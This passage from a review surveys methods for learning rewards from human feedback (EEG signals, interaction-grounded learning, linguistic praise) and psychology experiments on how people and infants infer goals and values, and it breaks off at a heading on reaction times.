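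A larger follow-up by Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, tested eight users for 500 actions each and gave more mixed results. They changed the algorithm because the earlier one could fail through overconfidence. The new version predicts each signal from all the others and is less easily misled by outliers. They also built in the fact that error signals have more power on average than signals for correct actions. This gives the learner a small part of the feedback model in advance, which helps when two tasks are mirror images of each other.

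Iturrate and colleagues then used the recorded signals to simulate what would have happened with ordinary calibration.

| Average per user | Learning during use | Simulated calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Actions spent on calibration | 0 | 202 |
| Actions until the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Learning during use was faster but less accurate. About 18% of the targets the learner reached were wrong, compared with about 2% in the simulation. An 18% error rate might be acceptable for a game but not for a wheelchair. Later targets took only about 60 actions each, because the learner could reuse the signals it had already labelled. Results varied a lot between users. One reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, while another reached two correct and two wrong.

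The users in these studies were very cooperative. In the second study, they kept their eyes still while the cursor moved and blinked only during breaks. The algorithm assumes that a user approves of an action exactly when it is the best one for her target, apart from occasional slips. Iturrate and colleagues warn that a user who changed her mind about the target partway through could greatly delay the learner or corrupt its labels. Studies with a few cooperative users can show that people's signals are consistent enough for the method to work under good conditions, but not how well it would work with a tired user or one who is unsure what she wants.

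### Instructions the robot cannot read

A teacher may also tell the robot what to do next. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, study a robot that recognises a set of gestures and knows that they are instructions, but does not know which action each gesture refers to. The robot can evaluate its actions using either a reward function or feedback from a teacher who marks them as right or wrong, so its problem is easier than the EEG learner's.

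The robot interprets a gesture by trying actions and seeing whether the result is better or worse than it expected. It measures this with the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, V(s) is the value it expected before it acted, and V(s′) is the value of the state it has reached. A positive δ suggests the action was a good response to the gesture. The robot combines the evidence from every state in which it saw the same gesture, so what it learns at one junction of a maze helps it at the next.

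Learning what a teacher's instructions mean can save a robot many tries. Suppose a maze has 100 junctions with three possible turns at each, and the robot can tell at once whether a turn was right. Without instructions, it needs an average of two tries per junction, or 200 in total. If the teacher uses one gesture for each turn, the robot needs an average of two tries to learn each of the three gestures and one try at each of the other 97 junctions, or 103 in total.

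Najar and colleagues tested their system on simulated object sorting and maze navigation, and then on a real robot. They report that the unlabelled instructions sped up learning and reduced the number of teaching signals the robot needed. Their simulations also included teachers who gave few instructions or wrong ones.

A robot may not know that a signal is an instruction. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes guidance about future actions from feedback about past ones. If a teacher says "left" just after the robot has turned right, she may be correcting that turn or telling it what to do at the next junction, so the robot could draw the wrong conclusion even if it knows what the word means.

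### Interaction-grounded learning

The EEG learner needs a list of possible tasks. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a few general assumptions about the feedback. Its motivating example is a prosthetic arm that has to adapt to its user's control signals. In each round, the learner observes a context, chooses an action and receives a feedback signal. The *latent reward*, which the learner never sees directly, is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong.

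Imagine that a woman thinks of a number from 1 to 10. A computer records her brain activity, shows her a number, and records her reaction. The three assumptions are:

- Her reaction carries information about whether the number was right.
- Once it is settled whether the number was right, her reaction does not depend on which number she was thinking of or which one she saw.
- Random guesses are usually wrong.

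The learner looks for two things at once: a policy π for choosing numbers, and a *decoder* ψ that turns each reaction into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It cannot simply maximise the estimated reward, because a decoder that gives every reaction a 1 would always win. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the difference between the estimated reward of π and that of random guessing. With the second assumption, they show that this difference equals

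(V(π) − V(random)) × Δψ

V is now the true average reward. Δψ is the decoder's average output when the number is right minus its average output when the number is wrong, so Δψ is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for one that gets everything backwards.

The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative. In the guessing game, random guesses are right 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a decoder that reads annoyance as approval, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The correct interpretation scores higher because a policy can beat random guessing by more than it can fall short of it. With only two numbers to guess from, random guesses would be right half the time, both interpretations would score 0.5, and the learner could not choose between them.

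The third assumption therefore determines which reactions are good. Since a random guess usually fails, the woman's most common reaction to random guesses probably means "wrong". The assumption is modest and resolves an ambiguity very similar to the one that Mindermann and Armstrong found between a person's reward function and its exact opposite. But a designer has to know that random guesses usually fail. If a household robot's actions are mostly harmless and its owner usually approves, the learner would mistake her approval for disapproval, and vice versa.

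Without the interaction, the learner might group the signals incorrectly. Recordings of a voice could cluster most naturally by loudness or by time of day, neither of which has to be related to approval. Xie and colleagues describe a case with several natural groupings, each correct for a different problem. A method that only clusters the signals must fail on at least one of these problems. Xie and colleagues' method can succeed on all of them because it also uses information about which actions led to which signals.

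The learner has to start with random actions to avoid settling on the reversed interpretation. The schedule in the theorem uses 2K²/η² of them, where K is the number of possible actions and η is the margin in favour of the correct interpretation. In the guessing game, K is 10 and η is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the learner would first make about 313 random guesses, most of them wrong. That is about as many trials as an ordinary EEG calibration, although the figure is a cautious one from a guarantee and a learner might need fewer.

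#### When the signal also contains the action

The second assumption is unrealistic for brain signals, because seeing a 7 produces a different brain response from seeing a 3, whether or not the number is right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly the original method can fail in this case. In the paper's example, the signal is the number shown, plus 1 if the number is right, with 11 counting as 1. A perfect policy produces each signal 10% of the time, as random guessing does, so it scores 0 with any decoder. A computer that always shows 1 and interprets the signal "1" as approval scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it is right only 10% of the time.

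The 2022 method learns a separate decoder for each action, so it compares reactions to a 7 only with other reactions to a 7. For each action, it trains two functions together, one that predicts the reward from the context and one that estimates it from the feedback. The functions must agree when the context and feedback come from the same round, and disagree when the learner pairs them at random from different rounds. Once the action is fixed, the hidden reward is the only link between context and feedback, so the functions can do this only by tracking the reward.

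The learner still doesn't know which reactions are good, because the data would look the same if every right action became wrong and every signal reversed its meaning. For each action, it therefore needs a policy under which it knows the action is usually right or usually wrong. Random guessing works here. A randomly chosen 7 is wrong 90% of the time, so the rarer kind of reaction to a 7 means "right".

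Xie, Saran and colleagues tested the method on a large collection of public classification datasets and on a simulated version of the guessing game that used real brain scans. These experiments test the algorithm on complex signals, but no user was reacting to the learner as it learned. The method also treats each round as a separate choice, so it does not have to plan or learn how its actions affect later states. Xie, Saran and colleagues also prove that some assumption is unavoidable. If the feedback contains only the context and the action, it adds nothing to what the learner already knew, and no method can work for every possible reward.

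### Feedback in ordinary language

A learner that understands a teacher's words may still not know what they refer to. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) divide each message into a sentiment (a number for how positive the message is) and the features the sentiment is about. The method for finding the features depends on the kind of message.

- "Good job" refers to whatever the learner has just done.
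- "You should have gone to the living room" refers to an action that the learner did not take.
- "Pink squares are valuable" refers directly to a feature.

The learner then assumes that the sentiment is roughly a weighted sum of the features:

sentiment ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The learner tries to estimate the rewards, represented by the weights w. Suppose it has collected three pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher says "Good job". The learner divides the credit in proportion, giving three quarters to pink squares and one quarter to blue circles. It can't tell from this message whether the teacher likes both, or likes pink squares so much that she doesn't mind the circle. The message "Pink squares are valuable" would resolve this ambiguity immediately.

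Sumers and colleagues first studied how people teach each other. In each of 104 pairs, a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher who could see what each shape was worth sent messages after each of ten rounds. Teachers evaluated the learner's behaviour in 63% of rounds, described features in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in 6%. They tended to start with descriptions and move to evaluations as the learner improved.

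Another 148 people then taught one of three artificial learners. The literal learner used only the sentiment and features in the message. The pragmatic learner also assumed that a teacher probably likes something she mentions without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", and that a feature she doesn't mention is probably not worth pursuing. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the conversations between people.

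| Learner | Average score, as a percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The two extra rules raised the score by about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The rules encode prior knowledge about teachers, and the small network did not learn enough of it from a few hundred rounds. The human learners, unlike the artificial ones, also saw their score after each round, so people who had only the messages would probably have scored somewhat lower.

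This experiment is better evidence about ordinary teachers than the EEG studies are. It had many more participants, and Sumers and colleagues kept data from pairs in which the teacher misunderstood the task or the learner ignored the messages. But they chose shapes and colours that are easy to name and gave the learner lists of synonyms for them. The learner knew every feature that could matter and only had to find out how much each was worth. A current language model could probably replace the synonym lists, but it would still have to work out what "good job" referred to.

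### Praise as information or as payment

Even if a learner knows that "good" means approval, it still has to decide how to interpret that approval. Najar and colleagues describe two approaches. In *reward shaping*, the learner converts praise into a number and adds that number to its reward. In *policy shaping*, the learner treats praise as information about which action the teacher thinks is right.

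Suppose a robot is three steps from a door. Its teacher says "good" after each step towards the door and a milder "no" after each step away, which the robot counts as +1 and −0.5. If the robot treats this feedback as a reward to maximize, walking to the door gives it a total of 3, but it can gain 0.5 per round trip by stepping forward and back indefinitely. Ng and colleagues described this failure for badly designed bonuses. The teacher could prevent it by making each "no" cancel a "good", but she would have to track her feedback carefully. If the robot instead treats the feedback as information about which steps are correct, it learns to step forward and walks to the door.

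The two approaches also differ when the teacher stops praising the robot, as a teacher may do once the robot has learned the route. A robot that treats praise as a reward then assigns the route a lower value, while one that treats praise as information can keep what it has learned.

According to Najar and colleagues, policy shaping has generally performed better than reward shaping in earlier work because it does not interfere with the reward function. But policy shaping gives the learner only a policy, which may be no use if the environment changes, for example if a door moves. Sumers and colleagues' learner avoids both problems by treating praise as a measurement of the reward. If it hears "good job" twice for the same behaviour, it becomes more certain of its estimate but does not count the reward twice.

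### Evaluators who do not see what happened

All these methods assume that the teacher knows what the learner did. Grizou and colleagues allow for a user who misjudges 10% of actions at random, but a teacher with a poor view makes the same mistake every time. This resembles the problem of a demonstrator who is wrong about the dynamics, except that the teacher is wrong about what has already happened.

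Suppose a woman rates a cleaning robot from the doorway. One day it washes the dirty cups and puts them in the cupboard. The next day it puts them in the cupboard unwashed. She sees a clear table both times and gives it 10 points. Let w₁ be the value she places on a clear table and w₂ the value she places on clean cups. A robot that assumes she saw everything reasons as follows:

- First day: w₁ + w₂ = 10
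- Second day: w₁ = 10

The robot concludes that w₂ is 0 and stops washing the cups. Allowing for random mistakes would not help for long. A robot that assumes she misjudges 10% of its actions would treat each approval of the unwashed cups as nine times as likely if she doesn't mind them as if she does. Three approvals would favour the wrong conclusion by 729 to 1.

A robot that models her beliefs would infer only that w₁ + w₂ = 10 from the two ratings, because she thought the cups were clean on both days. It would no longer have evidence that she is indifferent to dirty cups, but it would not know that she minds them either. To find out, it has to show her the cups. If she sees that they are dirty and gives the robot 2 points, then w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 8.

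This only works if the robot is right about what she could see. If she had looked in the cupboard on the second day and still given the robot 10 points, she wouldn't mind dirty cups, and a robot that assumed she hadn't looked would ignore good evidence of that.

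## Laboratory experiments on how people infer goals and rewards

People infer each other's goals all the time, and psychologists have tried to work out how. In some experiments, participants watch someone else act and judge what she wants. In others, they learn for themselves which actions are rewarded. Engineers running simulations check an algorithm's answer against the true reward function. Psychologists usually compare a model's answers with people's answers instead, so a good model of human judgement should make the same mistakes people do.

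### Working backwards from a path to a goal

*Inverse planning* is the theory that people infer a goal by assuming that the person they are watching plans sensibly, and then working backwards from her actions. It is the psychological counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

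The model uses the same calculation as Bayesian IRL, but with a goal in place of a reward function. Its planner is Boltzmann-rational and receives a small penalty for each step until it reaches the goal. The experiments compared several hypotheses about people's prior over goals.

Sixteen volunteers at MIT watched a dot move through a maze of 17 × 9 squares with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The cover story was that each dot was an intelligent alien filmed by scientists. Each of the 99 clips stopped before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four accounts:

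- The alien has a single goal and keeps it.
- The alien has one goal at a time but may switch to another after any step.
- The alien may visit some other place on the way to its final goal.
- The alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. This is a simple rule of thumb that ignores the rest of the path.

These accounts can disagree. Suppose that going round the wall is one step shorter than using the gap if the alien wants A, and two steps longer if it wants B. With β = 1, it goes round with probability 0.73 if it wants A and 0.12 if it wants B. The alien goes round, which raises the probability that it wants A from 50% to 86%. It next takes a step that suits both goals equally, then a step towards B, which it would take with probability 0.27 if it wanted A and 0.73 if it wanted B.

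| Observer's assumption | Chance of A after the ambiguous step | Chance of B after the step towards B |
|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes | 86% | 31% |
| The goal changes before each later step with probability 0.25 | 68% | 65% |
| Only the latest move matters | 50% | 73% |

The participants behaved like the observer who allows for occasional changes in goal. When an alien had gone round a wall with a gap, and its latest moves suited A and B equally, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. If the alien then turned towards B, they switched to B straight away.

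In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between each account's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Account | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
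| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal account was slightly but significantly better than the rule of thumb in both experiments. All four accounts produced similar answers for most of the clips in the first experiment. The evidence that people use the whole path comes mainly from a few cases like the one above, in which an alien did not take a shortcut.

The best-fitting chance of a goal change also rose from 0.25 per step in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second, while β fell from 2.0 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues point out that judging a path afterwards may be harder, and that they had told the second group that the scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". These values therefore describe what people assumed about aliens in a particular task, rather than a fixed prior that people bring to everything they watch.

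### Inferring beliefs as well as desires

The aliens could see the whole maze, but people often act without seeing everything around them. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues studied this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), using a story about a hungry student and three food trucks that sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

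If he plans perfectly and doesn't much mind walking, an observer can work out his preferences by elimination. There are six ways to rank three trucks. He walked past the Korean truck, so it is not his favourite, which leaves four rankings. He then turned away from the Lebanese truck, so he likes it less than the Korean one. That leaves only Mexican, Korean, Lebanese. The observer can therefore infer that he wanted the Mexican truck, which is not in the scene, and thought it might be in the far spot.

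The model in the study does the same with probabilities. It combines what the student could see from each place, how he should have updated his beliefs after seeing it, and how well each action serves his desires given those beliefs. An observer can use these steps to infer beliefs from actions or to predict actions from beliefs.

Sixteen people watched 73 short animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally expected to find in the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people online learned the student's preferences but could not see three food carts, some of which might be closed. They had to work out from his path where each cart was. In one case, he looked north, then west, and then returned to the north cart without checking the east. Participants concluded that his favourite cart was in the west and his second choice was in the north. The favourite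 must have been closed, because otherwise he would have stayed there, and if the west cart had been his last choice, he would have gone on to look east.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from his movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

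The numbers are correlations with people's average ratings on scenarios not used in fitting. Only the full model did well on all three tasks. The cart experiment is the stronger test because Baker and colleagues had not designed the model for that task.

The truck results need more caution. Simple movement cues predicted people's judgements about beliefs about as well as the full model did, although they needed five fitted weights. The high correlation for desires came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within each type, the model's predictions about desires had no detectable relation to people's ratings. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their 78 animations because the student's behaviour did not make sense for a rational agent. This was reasonable for testing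 the model on behaviour it could explain, but the results don't show what people conclude when someone behaves strangely.

Even so, the study is good evidence that people allow for mistaken beliefs, which maximum causal entropy IRL usually does not.

### Whether a good fit shows how people think

A model can match people's answers without working the way people do. For their food-truck model, Baker and colleagues argue only that people's judgements about beliefs and desires depend on each other as Bayes' rule requires. They do not claim that people consider every combination of a belief and a desire at every step, as their program does. An observer could instead watch the whole path, decide which truck the student likes best, and only then work out what he must have believed at the start. If both procedures give the same answers, ratings alone can't distinguish them.

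Many mental procedures can explain the same set of judgements, just as many reward functions can explain the same policy. A good fit still rules out procedures that give clearly different answers. For example, an observer who ignored the effort of walking would have rated the student's beliefs differently from these participants.

Averaging ratings across people makes it harder to tell what individuals do. Suppose 11 of 16 observers are certain that the alien wants A and the other five are certain that it wants B. The average rating for A is 69%, almost exactly what the changing-goal observer in the example would give after the ambiguous step, even though no one in the group is unsure. To test whether individuals weigh probabilities, researchers would have to compare the model with each person's ratings.

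People's inferences may not be correct in every setting. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan efficiently when they walk to get food, so observers who assume efficiency will usually be right. The same assumption may lead them to overestimate how well someone chooses a pension. Mindermann and Armstrong argued that people must share some assumptions about each other that they did not learn from behaviour alone. These experiments suggest that efficiency is one of those assumptions, but they do not show that a machine can safely adopt it.

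### What infants infer from effort

If the expectation that agents act efficiently develops early, it is less likely to depend on long experience of other people. In experiments that Baker and colleagues review, infants aged 6 to 12 months watched simple shapes move around obstacles. The infants could infer the environment, the action or the goal when given the other two. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), five-year-olds attribute beliefs and desires to people by assuming that people plan to get the most reward for the least cost. It was less clear whether infants also make this assumption.

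*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants can tell how much someone wants something from how hard they work for it. The infants watched an animated character face barriers of different heights. For one target, the character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one. If the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units of effort to the character, and the second between 2 and 3.

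The character then had both targets within easy reach. The infants looked longer when it went to the target it had worked less hard to reach, which the researchers interpreted as surprise. The character had reached each target equally often, so the infants could not have relied on counting its visits. They responded the same way when the researchers varied the width of a gap or the steepness of a ramp instead of the height of a barrier, so a preference for tall barriers cannot explain the result.

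An observer can learn more from the effort a character makes than from a simple choice. If the character only picked one of two targets, the observer would learn which one it preferred but not by how much. A completed jump puts a lower limit on a target's value, and a refusal puts an upper limit on it, both in units of effort. A learner that knows how much effort each action takes can use that effort as a scale for rewards.

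Looking times do not show how the infants reached their expectation. The infants might represent and weigh the character's desires and costs, or they might have learned a general rule that people prefer things they have worked for. Liu (2021) lists separate abilities that infants have in their first year, such as understanding goals, physical constraints, what others can see and what actions cost, but considers it an open question whether a single coherent theory connects them. Baker and colleagues describe a simpler possibility, proposed by Gergely and colleagues, in which infants relate an action to a goal and the visible surroundings without considering anyone's beliefs. Baker and colleagues' own food-truck model does include beliefs, but they tested it only on adults.

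### Predicting a predator in new surroundings

Knowing someone's reward function should help predict what they will do in places where they have not been observed before. Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, tested this with a game in which a player steers a robot across a grid of hexagons, collecting coins while avoiding a "blob monster". Each coin is worth 100 points, and being caught costs 1,000. The monster likes one of three things: trees, red ground or the player's robot. Its preference stays the same from game to game while the map changes.

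In the first of three experiments, 150 people predicted each of the monster's moves before they saw it. Their accuracy was well above chance and improved from one game to the next, although every game had a new layout. After each game, they also rated how much the monster liked each feature, and 99.3% of them did better than someone who had learned nothing about its preferences.

Wise and colleagues compared two explanations for the players' predictions. Players might learn the monster's habits, such as which direction it tends to move in, or they might work out where its preference would lead it on the current map. A mixture of the two fitted best, with an average weight of 0.87 on the monster's preference. However, the researchers gave this model the monster's true preference from the start, so the comparison shows that the players' predictions were close to those of someone who knew the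 preference, but not how the players learned it.

A separate set of models addressed that question, using the players' ratings of the monster's likes and dislikes. The best model tested hypotheses about the monster's preferences by checking how well each one explained the monster's moves. It outperformed maximum entropy IRL and several methods that ignored the layout of the map. But its adjusted R² was only 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect account of the ratings, so most of the variation in the ratings remains unexplained. The next best model scored −0.34, worse than guessing the average rating every time. The comparison with maximum entropy IRL was uneven, because that algorithm assumes that features stay in one place and so could not succeed when the monster was chasing the robot.

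In the other two experiments, Wise and colleagues examined how players use such knowledge. In one, they told 80 people that the monster liked trees, then had them choose between an area rich in coins and a sparser one. Players tended to enter the rich area only if the monster's route to the trees would not bring it too close. In the final experiment, with 280 people, some players were not told about the monster's preference, but they spent about as much time in the rich area as those who were (p = 0.90). Wise and colleagues suggest that people inferred the preference so quickly that not being told made no difference. Players kept further away when the monster's moves were partly random.

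The first experiment is good evidence that people can apply what they learn about someone's preferences in new surroundings, as IRL is supposed to do. But the participants had unusually strong prior knowledge. They knew that the monster liked exactly one of three visible things and that its preference stayed the same. They could also see the map and quickly learned how the monster moved. A player who started the game without instructions would have to discover all of this as well.

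### Goals that people invent

Outside the laboratory, people infer goals without being given a list of possibilities. A child throwing a ball at a wall may be trying to hit a particular brick, catch the rebound with one hand, or see how many throws she can make before the ball lands in the flower bed. Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected goals of this varied kind in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*. People recruited online played a game in which they chose the power and angle to launch a ball into a scene with bins, conveyor belts, portals and other objects. For each of five scenes, they invented a goal, wrote down how to score it, and demonstrated it with at least six shots. After excluding people who did not follow the instructions, the researchers had 394 goals.

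They represented each goal as a *reward-producing program*, a short program that takes the record of a shot and returns a score. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box on the way. A program can check whether something happened at any time during the shot, whether it was true at the end, or whether several things happened in order. It is therefore more flexible than a list that assigns rewards to places, and it serves some of the same purposes as the reward machines that Shehab and colleagues inferred. A language model first translated each participant's description into a program, and the researchers corrected the translation where necessary.

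Davidson and colleagues then tested whether an algorithm could match people's shots to their goals. With 100 levels of power and 360 angles, there are 36,000 possible shots, few enough to simulate all of them. For each candidate goal, the algorithm:

1. calculates the score of every possible shot;
2. spreads some of the credit to neighbouring shots, since a player may just miss the shot she intended;
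3. turns the scores into probabilities, so that better shots are more likely;
4. multiplies the probabilities of the shots the player actually made.

The algorithm picks the goal with the highest result. The true goal was always among the candidates, and the algorithm chose correctly more often than chance whether it had two candidates or eight. Davidson and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The result shows that people's demonstrations contain information about their goals, but not that people extract it this way, because no human observer took part in the inference.

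Inferring an invented goal is hard largely because the observer has to think of it first. Suppose 1,000 of the possible shots land in a basket, and 100 of those bounce off a shelf first. A player makes three shots that all bounce off the shelf and land in the basket. If she only wanted to reach the basket and picked at random among the shots that do so, the chance of three bounces would be one in 1,000. An observer who considers "bounce, then basket" as a possible rule will strongly favour it, but one who has never thought of the bounce as part of the game will confidently conclude that the goal is the basket. In experiments with labelled goals in a maze or a monster that likes one of three things, the experimenter supplies the possible goals, so participants don't have to think of them.

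The inventors did not fully understand their own goals at first either. Davidson and colleagues measured how much a goal's score drops when a player slightly misjudges the best shot. The inventors' ratings of a goal's difficulty had no clear relation to this measure before they tried to demonstrate the goal, and only a weak correlation (0.22) afterwards. People can apparently state a reward function precisely and still need experience to learn how hard it is to satisfy.

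These invented goals are closer to real ones than a letter in a maze is, but they are still more clearly defined than most real goals. The researchers asked for achievable goals that anyone could score objectively, and it would be hard to write a scoring program for a good conversation or a pleasant garden. Participants also knew that their shots were demonstrations, whereas people in everyday life mostly act without trying to show anyone what they want.

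### Learning which places pay

People who explore alone have no demonstrator to watch, so they have to try things and generalise from the results. Wu, Schulz and colleagues studied this in *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces* (2018), using grids of up to 121 tiles. Clicking on a tile revealed how many points it was worth, and nearby tiles tended to have similar values. Across three experiments, about 240 people tried to collect as many points as they could with too few clicks to try every tile.

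The researchers' best model has two parts. The first is *Gaussian process regression*, which estimates the reward of every tile, including those that the player has not tried, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It treats two tiles at distance d as similar to the degree

exp(−d² / 2λ²)

The number λ sets how far the learner generalises. Suppose tiles pay 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and a player's first click pays 90. The model would then expect the following rewards nearby:

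| Distance from the 90-point tile | Expected reward if λ = 2 | Expected reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 74 |
| 2 | 74 | 55 |
| 3 | 63 | 50 |

The second part chooses where to click next. Each tile gets a score equal to its expected reward plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score = expected reward + b × standard deviation of the estimate

With λ = 2 and b = 1, the tile that gave 90 scores 90, because its reward is already known. The tile next to it scores about 95 and a distant tile scores 70, so the player tries the neighbour. If the first click had given only 40, the neighbour would score about 51 and the distant tile would still score 70, so she would try a distant tile instead. The model also allows for some randomness in her choices.

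This model predicted people's choices better than models that learn about each tile separately. People evidently used the results of one click to judge tiles they had never tried. However, they generalised too narrowly, as the values of λ that best described their choices were smaller than those used to generate the grids. In the table, this is like a player using the λ = 1 column when the λ = 2 column is correct, and so treating a tile two steps from a good one as almost unknown.

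Wu and colleagues found in simulations that a learner who generalised too narrowly, with too small a λ, sometimes did as well as one with the correct value, or better. A player who generalises too widely may avoid a whole region after one bad click, which is harder to recover from than a few wasted clicks. People may also have understood how smooth the grid was but had trouble keeping track of many past results, since a small λ would fit their choices in that case too.

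The task isolates one kind of prior knowledge, the assumption that similar options have similar rewards. It does not test prior knowledge about what counts as a reward, because every tile shows its payment as a number, or about how one choice affects later options, because clicking on a tile does not change what a player can reach next.

### How people interpret feedback on their moves

A learner may get feedback on her actions before she reaches any goal, and must then work out what the feedback measures. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024), in *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, studied this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People recruited online solved a four-disk puzzle ten times, with different groups receiving different kinds of feedback, and then solved a harder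 five-disk puzzle five times without feedback. The feedback came from a program that had computed the value of all 81 arrangements of four disks, which showed whether a move had brought the player closer to the target.

Gupta and colleagues compared four models of how people use such feedback. In one, they ignore it when they choose a move, and in another they rely on it completely. The other two correspond to the difference between a value function and a reward function. If H(s, a) is the feedback on a move and k is how much weight the player gives it, she could use it to adjust her estimate of the move's long-term value,

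Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + k H(s, a)

or treat it as part of the immediate reward,

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + k H(s, a)

In the reward version, feedback on one move also affects the moves that lead up to it, while in the value version it affects only the move it refers to. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and k = 1 in the reward version, feedback of +1 on a move two steps ahead makes the current move look 0.81 better.

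They conclude that people treated the feedback as a sign of long-term success, and that it helped them learn the puzzle and transfer their skill to the harder one. Simply giving people intermediate goals did not significantly improve their learning. Their conclusion fits the distinction that Najar and colleagues draw between praise as information and praise as a reward, since people used the feedback as information. But the feedback in this experiment did measure long-term progress, so the participants interpreted it correctly. They might have interpreted a small payment for each move quite differently.

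Gupta and colleagues also note that the value version makes exactly the same predictions as a model in which people never change their estimates and the feedback only nudges their next choice. So they cannot tell from the choices they analysed whether a player has learned something about the puzzle or is just following a hint.

### Giving value to arbitrary outcomes

Most studies of human learning reward people with something they already value, such as money or points. But people can decide that almost anything counts as success, such as a particular arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) report six experiments on how people do this and why it is hard.

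In their basic task, a participant sees one of six pictures and presses one of three keys. Each picture has one correct key, which she must learn by trial and error over 12 encounters. In some blocks, a correct response earns "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In other blocks, she sees two abstract images before each picture, one labelled as the goal and one as the non-goal. The correct key produces the goal image, so she must remember which image was which to know whether she pressed the right key. If the outcome was good, she presses another key to "collect" it, which shows whether and how quickly she recognised it.

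#### More goals make learning slower

In Experiment 1, the researchers varied the number of pairs of goal and non-goal images in a block from one to four. They analysed data from 54 students. Even with one pair, accuracy was lower than with points (95% confidence interval for the difference: 3 to 10 percentage points). It fell further as the number of pairs increased.

This is surprising because only one pair mattered at a time, and the screen showed it at the start of every trial. Someone who remembered just the current goal for a few seconds would have done equally well with one pair or four. The students also recognised the goal images equally well in all these blocks. Molinaro and Collins infer that people try to keep track of all the goals, which uses some of the *working memory* (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once) they need to learn the keys.

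#### A simple rule helps

More images could also slow people down just because they are easy to confuse with each other, so Experiment 2 kept the number constant. Each block had eight figures that varied in shape, colour and whether they were filled in, and four of them were goals. In some blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals, for example if every filled-in figure was a goal. In others, a student had to consider all three features at once. For example, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle, a set that is hard to describe more briefly.

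The 51 students included in the analysis learned the keys better when one feature was enough (95% confidence interval for the difference, 3 to 13 percentage points), even though nobody had told them to look for a rule. Molinaro and Collins call this process *reward function compression*, in which a learner replaces a list of good outcomes with a simple rule, moves the rule into long-term memory, and can then evaluate new outcomes with little effort.

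The students recognised goals more accurately in the blocks with a simple rule, so part of the benefit could have come from making fewer mistakes about which outcomes were good. But the difference between the two kinds of block remained when the researchers accounted for whether a student had misjudged the outcome the last time she saw the same picture.

The other four experiments tested alternative explanations:

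- When the goal images changed on every trial, students still recognised them very well but learned the keys less well than with points. Simple lapses in recognition therefore cannot explain the cost.
- When the same goal images appeared throughout, learning started out worse than with points but eventually became about as efficient.
- When a block had too many goals to keep in mind, showing each one more often did not help.
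- When an image could be a goal on one trial and a non-goal on another, learning was worse than when the labels stayed the same.

The last result is the best evidence that people form a lasting reward function, because someone who evaluated each outcome only against the current instruction would not have been affected by what the image had meant earlier.

#### What the reaction times add

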